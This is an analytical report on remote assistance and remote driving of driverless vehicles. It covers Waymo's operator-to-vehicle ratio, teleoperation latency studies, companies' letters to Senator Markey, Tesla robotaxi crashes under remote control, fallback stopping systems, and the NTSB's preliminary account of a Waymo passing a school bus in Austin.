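Waymo has published how many assistants it has on duty, which Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* called an important clue to how often its vehicles ask for help. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were working worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* gave the ratio as roughly one assistant for every 41 vehicles, though 3,000 divided by 70 is nearly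 43. Futurism took the ratio as support for Waymo's claim that software controls the vehicles the vast majority of the time.

The ratio at least rules out a hidden remote driver for every car. Not all 3,000 vehicles move at once, but together they drive four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. If a moving vehicle averages 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 23 for each assistant.

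Estimating the request rate takes a few more steps. A week has 168 hours, so 70 assistants provide 11,760 assistant-hours a week, and four million miles divided by that gives about 340 miles per assistant-hour. The number of requests an assistant answers in an hour depends on how long each one takes and how much of the hour the assistant is busy:

miles per answered request = 340 × seconds per request ÷ (3,600 × share of time busy)

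If a request takes 30 seconds and assistants are busy half the time, each assistant answers 60 requests an hour, which works out to one request for about every 6 miles the fleet drives. If they are busy a tenth of the time, each answers 12 an hour, or one request per 28 fleet miles. Waymo has published neither the average handling time nor the share of time its assistants are busy, and modest changes to these assumptions change the estimate a lot.

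| Time per request | Miles per answered request, assistants busy half the time | Miles per answered request, assistants busy a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 | 9 |
| 30 seconds | 6 | 28 |
| 2 minutes | 23 | 113 |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest, and all the estimates are consistent with 70 people on duty. Other facts widen the range further. The 70 include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend a long time on one collision or one conversation with the police, so fewer than 70 people answer routine questions. A company must also staff for its busiest hours and for surges in requests, which leaves assistants idle at other times.

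A request takes up more of an operator's time than clicking an answer, because an operator who switches to another vehicle must first work out what is happening around it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a "context-switch cost" in *FleetAgent*, and they built an AI assistant to shorten this step. The assistant receives a compact message about the road, nearby objects and the vehicle's planned path, then writes a short explanation and scores how urgently the vehicle needs attention. In their tests it took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, which is not negligible if a request takes only 10 seconds to answer.

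The calculation also covers only requests that occupy an assistant. If the "vast majority" that Waymo's ADS resolves by itself meant nine in ten, one answered request per 28 miles would correspond to one request sent about every 3 miles. A critic could quote the 3-mile figure and Waymo the 28-mile figure for the same fleet.

Newer figures show how quickly Waymo has grown but don't settle how often its vehicles ask for help. In February it was providing over 400,000 paid rides a week in six cities. *Waymo hits 500k rides/week*, in the trade newsletter AV Fleet Brief, later reported 500,000 in ten cities. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, and noted that nearly half of Waymo's miles there are driven without a passenger.

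Waymo does not seem to have published a newer count of assistants to compare with these rides. It told Markey that its staffing would change with the request rate, so combining February's staff count with September's traffic would be a mistake. That calculation would give 425 miles per assistant-hour instead of 340 if weekly mileage had risen to five million with the same 70 people.

### Dependence, cost and danger

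A high request rate shows that a fleet depends on people, and it costs money because someone has to answer. Whether it also indicates danger depends on what would happen if no one answered. France's transport ministry makes a similar distinction in *Automated road transport systems* (DGITM, 2024), a methodological document on remote intervention. If a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, the developer must include that intervention when demonstrating that the system is safe. Aurora says its trucks do not rely on remote intervention for safety, since a truck that gets no reply would make a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

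A count of requests for help doesn't distinguish urgent requests from minor ones. One fleet might send a request every 5 miles, mostly to check the cabin or get a second opinion on a decision the ADS could make anyway. Another might send one every 500 miles, but only when its sensors report an obstacle and it needs a human to confirm that the way is clear. The second fleet is much cheaper to run, but a wrong answer could send one of its vehicles into the obstacle. On the urgency scale that Peng and colleagues use, a maneuver that is safe but inefficient scores 5 and an immediate safety problem scores 10.

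A falling request rate is ambiguous too. Waymo's requests per mile may have dropped because the ADS can now interpret more scenes, as the company says. A developer could also reduce requests by letting the ADS proceed alone at lower confidence, and some of its vehicles would then drive on when they should have requested help.

The request rate still has some effect on safety, because a person could make a mistake in each answer. At one answered request per 28 miles, Waymo's assistants would have given about 141,000 answers a week in February. If one answer in 5,000 were wrong, a hypothetical error rate, they would have given 28 wrong answers a week, or about 140 at one request per 6 miles. How many of those could hurt anyone depends on what the questions were about and how many wrong answers the vehicles rejected.

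## How does communication delay affect advice and control?

A remote assistant's answer can be wrong by the time the vehicle acts on it, because the street may have changed since the assistant saw it. Part of this delay is latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote operator. A few tenths of a second of latency can make a remote driver drift out of the lane. Remote assistance takes seconds because a person has to look at the scene and decide, so latency is only a small part of the request-to-answer time, which runs from the vehicle's request to the arrival of a reply.

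### Where the time goes

In remote driving, a camera captures the scene, a computer encodes the video, and a network carries it to a screen. The driver reacts, and the command travels back to the motors that steer or brake the vehicle. "Glass-to-glass" latency is the delay between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the screen. "Motion-to-motion" latency is the delay between the driver moving the wheel and the matching movement in the vehicle. The two add up to the end-to-end latency, which excludes the driver's reaction time.

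In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of the delay on a research car in Luxembourg. (Most latency researchers use "teleoperation" to mean remote driving.) They attached gyroscopes to the steering wheels of the car and the remote station. When the car's wheel began to turn, a small computer lit an LED in front of the camera, and a light sensor on the remote screen detected when the LED appeared there. GPS kept the clocks at the two ends synchronized to within about 13 millionths of a second.

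The median end-to-end latency was 498 milliseconds (ms) over a commercial 5G network and 516 ms over the 4G network. The table gives an approximate breakdown of the 5G latency.

| Stage | How Provost and colleagues obtained the figure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Camera capture | Subtracted the other video stages from the total | 120 ms |
| Preparing and encoding the video | Frame interval plus software timestamps | 39 ms |
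| Network, car to station | Average image size divided by the data rate | 15 ms |
| Decoding | Software timestamps | 10 ms |
| Display | Half the screen's refresh interval | 8 ms |
| Human reaction | Outside the measurement | – |
| Reading and processing the command | Timing of USB data and the rate of the control software | 25 ms |
| Network, station to car | Captured data packets | 10 ms |
| Steering actuation | Subtracted the other command stages from the total | 270 ms |

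The network took about 25 ms, or 5% of the total, while the camera and steering took almost 400 ms, so a faster network would have helped this car very little. The camera and steering figures are the least certain because they include any delay the other measurements missed. For example, dividing image size by data rate gives the time needed to send an image but not all of its travel time, so the camera figure may include some network delay.

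The measured latency also depends on when timing begins. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier test of the same kind of system, with median motion-to-motion latencies above 750 ms, compared with just over 300 ms in the 2026 paper. The earlier test used a magnetic sensor that responded only when the wheel passed a certain point, whereas the gyroscopes used in 2026 detect the start of the movement. The 2026 paper attributes the difference to this change of method.

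Krecht, Budai and colleagues (2023) drove a car from about 150 km away over a private 5G network and reported a much shorter delay than in Luxembourg in *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles*. The signal's round trip averaged about 30 ms, or 120 ms with software and actuators included. They considered this satisfactory at urban speeds but did not break the delay down by stage, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better equipment.

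At 25 mph a vehicle covers 11.2 meters every second, or 2.8 meters in 250 ms. The distance it travels before it responds to a hazard is:

distance = speed × (video delay + reaction time + command delay)

If a driver in the car takes one second to react, a car at 25 mph travels 11.2 meters before braking begins. If a remote driver reacts equally fast but the connection adds 500 ms of end-to-end latency, the car travels 16.8 meters. The extra 5.6 meters is longer than most cars, and neither figure includes the braking distance.

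Measuring latency in one direction requires two clocks that agree, since a clock that is 50 ms ahead causes a 50 ms error. A round-trip measurement needs only one clock but cannot show which direction is slow. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) write the sending time into a small patch of pixels in every video frame. The receiving computer reads the patch and corrects for the difference between the clocks.

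### How much delay can a remote driver tolerate?

The 300 ms figure that Markey's office quotes comes from *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), a simulator study in which 28 people drove through several scenarios under different delays. Their driving was already worse at about 300 ms, and they lost confidence in remote driving as the study went on. Variable latency did not consistently make their driving worse.

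A more recent experiment found a similar threshold with a mobile robot. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steered the robot under six levels of delay, and their speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. The sample was small (ten participants, judging from the statistics), and a robot is much easier to stop than a car. Slowing down is also a sensible response to delay, because the robot then travels a shorter distance before the operator sees what it has done.

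Khalil and Kwon ran 180 simulated drives in which software, instead of a human, steered a car remotely to keep it in its lane. The software used only the delayed video, and the target speed was 30 km/h. The car completed every route with a one-way video delay of 150 ms, but fewer than half at 225 ms. Delaying the steering commands as well made it fail sooner.

The sharp drop occurs because the delay makes the controller correct steering errors too late. Suppose the car is left of center and the controller steers right. By the time the video shows the car back in the middle, the car has already passed it and is swinging the other way. With enough delay, each swing can be larger than the last. A human might slow down or anticipate the car's movement, so 225 ms is not a limit for human drivers. It is also a one-way video delay, so it is not directly comparable to thresholds that count the delay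 of the whole system.

Low speed makes delay easier to manage but doesn't remove the problem. In lane-change tests for *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), an operator drove at 1.2 meters per second, slower than a normal walk, on a road banked at 5 degrees. With a latency of 500 ms and the steering aid switched off, the inner wheel ended up an average of 15 cm over the lane border across three trials.

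### Averages, spikes and dropouts

Even when the average delay is low, there may be moments when a remote driver cannot see what is happening. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) drove loops through central Minneapolis about 70 times for *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, streaming sensor data to a server in the same area. They compared the delays with targets from the 5G Automotive Association, which allow 100 ms for video to reach the operator and 20 ms for commands to reach the vehicle.

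With the raw feed from one front camera, the median network delay was 73.5 ms, but 8.7% of frames took more than half a second. When the network carries less data than the camera produces, new frames have to wait behind old ones, so the delay grows and the operator sees an increasingly outdated scene. Compressing the video with the most effective format reported for this test cut the share of frames exceeding the 100 ms target to 0.487%, including the time for encoding and decoding.

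That share amounts to about 17.5 seconds of late video per hour. If the late frames are scattered, an operator may hardly notice them. But if they come one after another at an intersection, the operator may miss a pedestrian. Fezeu and colleagues object to relying on the low overall percentage for the same reason.

The worst delays often came when the phone link switched from one base station to another. During one loop with three cameras, the network delay rose from 0.1 seconds to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than 30 seconds. At 25 mph, a car has moved 45 meters by the time a picture is 4 seconds old. Commands were delayed less than video because they contain so little data. Their median delay was 17.29 ms, but more than a third missed the 20 ms target.

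Provost and colleagues tested a parked car, so their results include the slow steering motor but not these changes of base station. Fezeu and colleagues measured the network on the move but did not count the time the steering takes to respond. A remote driver on a public road would have to cope with both the slow steering and the changes of base station.

Software can smooth out small variations in delay by holding early frames until later ones arrive, which lengthens the average delay. It cannot compensate for a complete loss of signal, so a remotely driven vehicle needs a way to stop by itself. In remote assistance, the ADS is already driving. Motional told Markey that its vehicles perform a minimal risk maneuver if the connection fails during an exchange. Waymo's assistants must escalate a request when latency becomes significant, and Waymo's ADS is designed to look for a safe place to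 pull over if the connection remains unstable.

### What the companies' figures measure

The figures below come from the companies' letters and from follow-up answers that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case | What the figures describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms | No figure | Median, one-way |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 ms | No figure | Median, one-way |
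| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Usual range from vehicle to center; direction of worst case unclear |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure | One-way |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | No figure | One-way, by direction |
| Zoox | No figure | 333 ms | Direction unclear |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure | No figure | – |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies because they measure different things. Waymo reports a median, which half of its signals exceed, while May Mobility gives a range for what "generally" happens. Motional reports the video delay separately from the much shorter delay for the reply, but Waymo gives a single figure without specifying the direction. May Mobility's typical latency is among the lowest, but its worst case is the longest that any of the companies gave.

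The companies may also have counted different stages. Waymo defines latency as the time needed to send information between assistant and vehicle, but doesn't say whether this includes delays from the camera and screen. The "total delay" of a few hundred milliseconds in Nuro's letter could cover more stages than the 200 ms one-way latency the company later gave. In Luxembourg the camera alone took about 120 ms, so a company that starts measuring at the camera could report almost twice the latency of one that starts when data enters the network.

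"Worst case" is also vague. Fezeu and colleagues recorded delays of several seconds on an ordinary 5G network, so 333 or 500 ms is presumably not the longest delay Zoox or May Mobility has had. Each figure may be a high percentile, or the delay at which the system treats the connection as lost.

Markey asked the companies for the average and worst-case time from a vehicle's request until a human begins to deal with it, and from the human's input until the vehicle carries it out. Most of them answered a different question. In their letters, May Mobility and Nuro gave signal delays instead. Only Waymo also estimated the whole wait.

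### How advice becomes stale

If an assistant takes 10 seconds to answer a vehicle's request, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 meters per second moves 14 meters in that time, enough to cross a typical street. In 250 ms, the same pedestrian moves only 35 cm. The table compares the two delays for other road users, assuming a cyclist rides at 5 meters per second.

| Object | Movement in 250 ms | Movement in 10 seconds |
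|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 0 m | 0 m |
| Pedestrian | 0.35 m | 14 m |
| Cyclist | 1.25 m | 50 m |
| Car at 25 mph | 2.8 m | 112 m |

The time between request and answer therefore matters much more to an adviser than network latency. Assistants at companies such as Waymo watch live video, so an answer that takes 10 seconds isn't necessarily based on a 10-second-old picture. An assistant who looks at the scene just before replying may have information that is well under a second old. But one who checks the sidewalk and then spends eight seconds drawing a path is relying on an eight-second-old view of the sidewalk, even with a perfect connection.

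The effect of delay also depends on what the advice is about. "The left lane is closed" will probably still be true a minute later, while "You can go now" may be false within a second. A suggested path falls in between, since the cones along it stay where they are but people can walk into it. Delay therefore does the least harm when the human explains the lasting features of a scene and leaves the timing to the ADS.

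A company can also limit how old an instruction can be. May Mobility told Markey that its system blocks expired commands, but did not say how soon a command expires. This should stop late instructions from reaching the vehicle, but it would not help with an answer that arrives promptly and is based on something the assistant saw too long ago.

Zoox says the vehicle will not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the assistant's video or audio is stale. As with any onboard check, this is more plausible when a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path than when the assistant gives outdated advice about whether a police officer is still holding back traffic.

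### Does advice from overseas add danger?

Markey's office argues that distance raises the risk of lag and disruption, which could lead an assistant to give outdated guidance in a dangerous situation. It cites Waymo's latency, which is two-thirds higher from abroad than from its US centers. Waymo replies that network distance matters more than physical distance. Its US centers are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. For comparison, Waymo notes that a blink lasts 100 to 400 ms.

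The comparison between the US centers is weak evidence. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so 1,000 miles adds only about 8 ms, which rounding could easily hide in a figure of "approximately" 150 ms. A cable from the American west coast to the Philippines would be roughly 12,000 km long, which adds at least 60 ms each way before any detours or processing. Distance could therefore explain much of the extra 100 ms. Waymo's overseas connection is slower, as Markey's office says, but the route and equipment also affect the delay, as Waymo says. Motional's assistants all work in Las Vegas, yet its reported delay from vehicle to assistant is longer than Waymo's from abroad.

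Moving assistants overseas could make their advice more dangerous, because people and vehicles keep moving during the added delay. If the connection is 100 ms slower in each direction, an exchange takes 200 ms longer, and a pedestrian walks 28 cm in that time. The extra 200 ms is 4% of an exchange that lasts 5 seconds. An assistant who hesitates for one extra second adds five times as much delay as the move overseas.

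An extra 200 ms of latency slightly raises the chance that the scene changes before an answer arrives. If something relevant changes about once a minute, the chance of a change during those 200 ms is about 0.3%, compared with about 15% during a 10-second exchange. Over many thousands of answers, the extra latency would occasionally make a difference, though the vehicle would still have a chance to notice the change.

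Neumeier and colleagues tested people who were driving, so their 300 ms benchmark does not settle the dispute. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. The newer experiments described here do not identify one either, because they measure steering, video or the network and do not test whether late advice leads to a bad maneuver. Krecht and colleagues, who count remote assistance as a form of teleoperation, say only that its requirements are "slightly looser" than those of remote control. There may be no single safe limit, because a delay that is harmless for a question about a closed lane could be too long for an order to stop.

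Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection contributed to the incorrect answer in the school bus case. A bus normally keeps its stop sign out for many seconds. The extra 100 ms of delay on an overseas video link would have changed what the assistant saw only if the sign had moved within that tenth of a second. It seems much more likely that the sign came out while the assistant was still answering, or that the assistant misread the picture, and either could have happened wherever the assistant was located.

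Latency would matter more if a vehicle relied on an assistant to tell it to stop for a sudden hazard. At 25 mph, it would travel another 2.2 meters during an extra 200 ms of delay. Waymo says its requests for help are not designed for real-time collision avoidance, and it leaves the most complex emergencies to its US team. If so, the overseas assistants mostly answer questions for which an extra 200 ms makes little difference. Waymo could test this by comparing how often its vehicles reject or delay suggestions from each country for the same type of request, but its letter to Markey contains no such comparison.

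## What happens when a remote operator takes the controls?

Of the seven companies that replied to Markey, only Tesla said that its staff may drive a vehicle remotely. Between July 2025 and August 2026, five Tesla robotaxis hit something at less than 10 mph while a remote operator was driving. In most cases, the operator took over because the software could not get the car any further, and then made a mistake.

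### How Tesla and Waymo move a stuck vehicle

In its letter to Markey of 26 March 2026, Tesla called direct control the "final escalation maneuver". An operator can first advise the vehicle, change its path, or send a command such as a "nudge", a short, slow move forward or backward. If none of this works, the operator may ask to drive. The ADS must grant access, and the vehicle must be moving at 2 mph or less, though Tesla says elsewhere in the letter that direct input can begin only from a standstill. The system checks the connection and the vehicle's health before accepting commands, limits acceleration, and caps the speed at 10 mph. Tesla says direct control lets it move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for a first responder or field staff.

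The speed cap probably does more to limit the damage from mistakes than to prevent them. Tesla did not say whether the ADS still brakes for obstacles while a person drives. If it does, the five crashes show that this braking does not prevent every collision.

Waymo's tool is much narrower and is only for a vehicle that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can "prompt" the vehicle to move forward a short distance at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

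Tesla's direct control is remote driving under both SAE's definition and the Law Commission's, because a person steers and accelerates in real time. Remote driving doesn't by itself rule out Level 4, as SAE's example of the broken-down delivery vehicle shows.

Tesla's nudge and Waymo's tool are harder to classify. Neither company said whether the ADS first checks that the way is clear or the command goes straight to the motor and steering. A direct command would be remote driving, even at 2 mph. Waymo's "fixed steering angles" suggest that the ADS does not plan the path in the usual way, so the tool looks closer to remote driving than the word "prompt" implies. Under the British test, an agent who watched the cameras in order to stop the vehicle would be driving it either way. Waymo's statement that it "has not used" remote driving can still be true, because the company could have built the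 tool without using it.

### Five crashes under remote control

Companies that operate automated vehicles must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and each report includes a short narrative written by the company. Tesla withheld its narratives as confidential until May 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) then set out all 17 narratives. A remote operator was driving in two of the crashes.

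In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped on the right side of an Austin street and would not proceed, so the safety monitor on board requested support. A remote operator took over, accelerated and turned left across the street. The operator then drove "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence", according to the narrative quoted in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The vehicle was moving at 8 mph. In January 2026, another safety monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The operator took control of the stopped vehicle, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front left fender and tire.

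Neither vehicle had a passenger. It is unclear whether the July crash hurt the safety monitor. Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control* mentions minor injuries. Alvarez lists none for that crash but lists minor pain for a safety monitor in a different July crash, in which an SUV hit the robotaxi from behind. One account may therefore link the injury to the wrong crash.

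Markey asked every company to describe any crash in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla replied after both crashes, but it did not answer that question and said that answering some of his questions would expose trade secrets.

The third crash happened in May 2026 and became public in July through Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). A robotaxi had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While an operator was getting it out, it went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump". In its narrative, Tesla refers to a "remote assistance operator", but it listed the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)" for the first time in any of its reports.

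UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* repeats Electrek's report of two more crashes, both in August 2026. In Dallas, a robotaxi had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV, and the operator drove it forward into the SUV. In Austin, an operator steering between a utility pole and a dumpster in an alley hit the dumpster.

The last column of the table shows how far each vehicle would travel in half a second, roughly the end-to-end latency of the research car in Luxembourg.

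| Crash | Object hit | Speed | Distance in half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | Metal fence | 8 mph | 1.8 m |
| Austin, January 2026 | Construction barricade | 9 mph | 2.0 m |
| Houston, May 2026 | Tree stump | 2 mph | 45 cm |
| Dallas, August 2026 | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | 9 cm |
| Austin, August 2026 | Dumpster | 1 mph | 22 cm |

Tesla has not published its latency, and the accounts of these crashes do not mention it. Half a second of delay would have mattered in Dallas only if the operator meant to stop or turn within a few centimeters of the SUV. A misjudged gap seems a more likely cause there, and probably at the dumpster too. At 8 or 9 mph, a car travels about 2 meters in half a second, so delay could have contributed to the first two crashes. But an operator with no delay could also have picked the wrong path or failed to notice the barricade.

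The accounts also leave out what the operators could see, how long they had been driving, whether they braked, and whether the ADS tried to stop the car. They don't explain why the safety monitors in the first two cars failed to prevent the collisions. A monitor who has just asked for help may assume that the remote operator knows what they are doing, but this is a guess.

### How risky is Tesla's remote driving?

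Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but this would be true of any set of crash reports, because companies don't file them for interventions that go well. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take control, so the crash rate is unknown. Five crashes in 100 remote drives would be alarming, while five in 50,000 might compare well with how often ordinary drivers crash while parking.

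*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026, so remote operators were driving in about 12% of them. If direct control is as rare as Tesla says, and never faster than 10 mph, it must account for much less than 12% of the fleet's miles. By this rough comparison, crashes are probably much more frequent per mile under remote control than under the ADS.

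That comparison is unfair to the remote operators, because they drive mainly where the software has failed. A fairer test would be whether someone driving from inside the car would have hit the same dumpster. That would be the right comparison for a company choosing between remote driving and sending a field worker, but it can't be made from the crash data.

Anyone who only counts entries in the database can also misread the reports. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported its ADS as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, and in two of them it did not mark a remote operator in the driver field. A researcher who relied on the ADS entry could therefore blame the software for a person's mistake, and a search of the driver field for remote operators would find only three of the five crashes.

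Motorhead also found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. This supports the two companies' statements that their staff do not drive vehicles remotely, though it relies on the companies' own descriptions. Bad advice from remote staff can also contribute to a crash while the ADS is driving, and this finding does not show whether that has happened.

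Waymo's unused tool moves a vehicle a short distance forward at fixed steering angles. It would be of little use on a dead-end road, where the car presumably has to turn around or back out, although Electrek considers it an almost exact fit for the Houston situation. The Houston car hit the stump at only 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's tool, so Waymo's restrictions on where the tool applies and how far the vehicle moves may protect the vehicle more than the low speed does.

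### What a remote driver cannot see or feel

According to Futurism, WIRED lists incomplete situation awareness and latency as separate risks of direct remote control. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. A faster network improves the operator's awareness only a little, because much of what a driver in the car would perceive doesn't appear on the operator's screen.

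A remote driver sees only what the cameras cover, so grass or a fender may hide an object that someone standing beside the car would notice. A driver in the car who is unsure about a gap can lean forward, look over a shoulder, or get out and check.

Distance is also harder to judge on an ordinary screen. In the car, a driver's two eyes see nearby objects from slightly different angles, and small head movements make those objects shift against the background. A flat picture from a fixed camera removes both cues, which are most useful within a few meters, the range that matters when a car squeezes past a dumpster. A wide-angle lens shows more of the street but makes close objects look smaller, and therefore farther away. Lines on the screen that mark the vehicle's width and predicted path can help, as in a parking camera.

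People judge speed partly by how quickly the scene moves past the edges of their vision, so a narrow picture can make a vehicle seem slower than it is. The screen shows the speed as a number, but the remote driver has to look at it. The remote driver also feels no braking, tilt or bump. Someone in the car can feel a front wheel start to climb a curb and stop, while a remote driver may see only a jolt in the picture, after the video delay.

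The remote driver also starts without context. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a vehicle only when software assigns it to them, so they have not seen the street it came down. Starting from a standstill may be the most valuable of Tesla's restrictions because it lets operators look around before moving, but it only helps if they take the time to do so. Tesla did not tell Markey whether operators must check the surroundings first.

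The experiments on delay do not show how much each of these limits matters, because they varied the delay but not the operator's view. To separate the effects of perception from those of delay, researchers could have the same people drive through narrow gaps both from inside a car and from a remote station with almost no delay.

### Services built on remote driving

Some companies, such as Elmo and Berlin-based Vay, use remote drivers for whole journeys instead of rescues. Their remote drivers sit at a station with a steering wheel and pedals, and the vehicle does not need an ADS. At Vay, a remote driver brings an empty rental car to a customer, who then drives it.

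A full-time remote driver, such as Vay's, has followed the road since the trip began, so missing context is less of a problem than for a Tesla operator who joins partway through. But the full-time driver depends on the connection for the whole trip, at ordinary traffic speeds. Tesla's crashes are therefore weak evidence about how safe Vay is.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for deciding where remote driving is acceptable. The paper uses "teleoperation" for both remote driving and remote assistance. Ole Hans, who works in Vay's safety department, developed the framework with other researchers. Before adding a region, a company examines the roads and their speed limits, then estimates how often the connection will fail there. It also tests the network, the vehicle system and the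 remote drivers. If monitoring later detects a change, the vehicle goes into a minimal risk state until the company has evaluated the change.

The framework uses a model to predict connection failures because measuring them takes so much driving. To show with 95% confidence that the connection fails less than once per 100,000 miles, a company would need to drive about 300,000 miles without a failure. A model reduces that work, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the model. Even with careful road selection, assessing Vay's safety record would require comparing its crashes per remotely driven mile with those of ordinary drivers on similar trips.

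The claim about Chinese fleets in the companies' letters comes from Waymo, a competitor, which wrote that "unlike other U.S. and Chinese companies", it has never used remote teleoperation, evidently meaning remote driving. Waymo linked to press articles but gave no figures on how often Chinese operators drive or how often they crash. Its claim is therefore weak evidence of how those fleets work, and it provides none about their safety.

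### Why the vehicle must be able to stop alone

Suppose a driverless vehicle reaches roadworks that its ADS cannot handle, and a remote driver takes it through. Brettin and colleagues consider what happens if the connection fails halfway and the remote driver can no longer steer or brake. The ADS is still on board, but the roadworks are outside its operational design domain, so the company can't assume that it will stop the vehicle safely there. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that another car runs into it.

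A second network connection makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Both depend on cell towers and on how many other people are using them, which the manufacturer does not control. Brettin and colleagues therefore think a safety case should rest on the vehicle's ability to stop, not on the connection holding.

The simplest response to a lost connection is to brake in a straight line. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), researchers simulated this using the distances that drivers kept from the car in front in recorded traffic. They simulated the following driver in two ways, once with a standard model of how drivers adjust to the car ahead and once with a driver who brakes fully after a fixed reaction time. Rear-end collisions were possible under reasonable assumptions about reaction time. They present this as a plausibility argument, and it does not give a crash rate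 for real remotely driven vehicles.

A simple calculation shows why choosing a different braking force doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two cars are traveling at 30 mph, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and can brake at 8 meters per second squared:

- If the remotely driven car also brakes at 8 meters per second squared, it stops in 11 meters, but the driver behind needs a gap of at least 20 meters to avoid it.
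- If it brakes at 3 meters per second squared, the driver behind needs only about 5 meters, but the remotely driven car travels 30 meters before it stops, and nobody is watching the road ahead.

To choose well between these, the vehicle has to detect what is in front of it and behind it. It may also have to steer, because stopping in a straight line on a bend can take it out of its lane. BSI Flex 1886, a British standard for remotely operated vehicles that Brettin and colleagues quote, calls a straight-line stop "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios". The standard requires the vehicle to have some onboard self-driving ability, at least for a minimal risk maneuver when the link degrades or fails.

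Other researchers have proposed that a remote driver always keep a free corridor ahead, long enough for the vehicle to stop if the connection drops. This would keep the vehicle from hitting obstacles in front, provided that nobody steps into the corridor, but a car behind could still hit it.

Brettin and colleagues propose a separate onboard system that only brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. It could be simpler than an ADS because it has to find a safe place to stop, not get through the roadworks. The remote driver could then drive only where this system works. This would make remote driving less useful, because a person could no longer take the vehicle everywhere the ADS cannot go. For example, if the backup system cannot recognize workers among the cones, the vehicle should not enter the site under remote control, however good the connection is.

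Tesla's speed cap reduces the problem. At 10 mph, a car that brakes hard stops in a little over a meter, so even a crude automatic stop would prevent many collisions. But Tesla's letter describes the connection check before the system accepts commands, not what the vehicle does if the connection fails while an operator is driving.

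## Can the vehicle catch a remote assistant's mistake?

A driverless vehicle can reject advice that would steer it into something its sensors detect, but it is much less likely to reject a wrong answer to a question it could not settle itself. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, asked a remote assistant about it, received a wrong answer and drove past while students were boarding.

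### What happened in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 AM, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no median, so Texas law also required oncoming drivers to stop.

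The Waymo, which had nobody on board, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo, and none of them crashed.

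The NTSB released these preliminary facts on 3 March 2026, and in September its page still described them as subject to change. The agency had not yet determined a probable cause, its formal conclusion about why an event happened. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributes to the NTSB a conclusion it had not reached, though the article says the investigation is ongoing. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so the final report may not appear before 2027.

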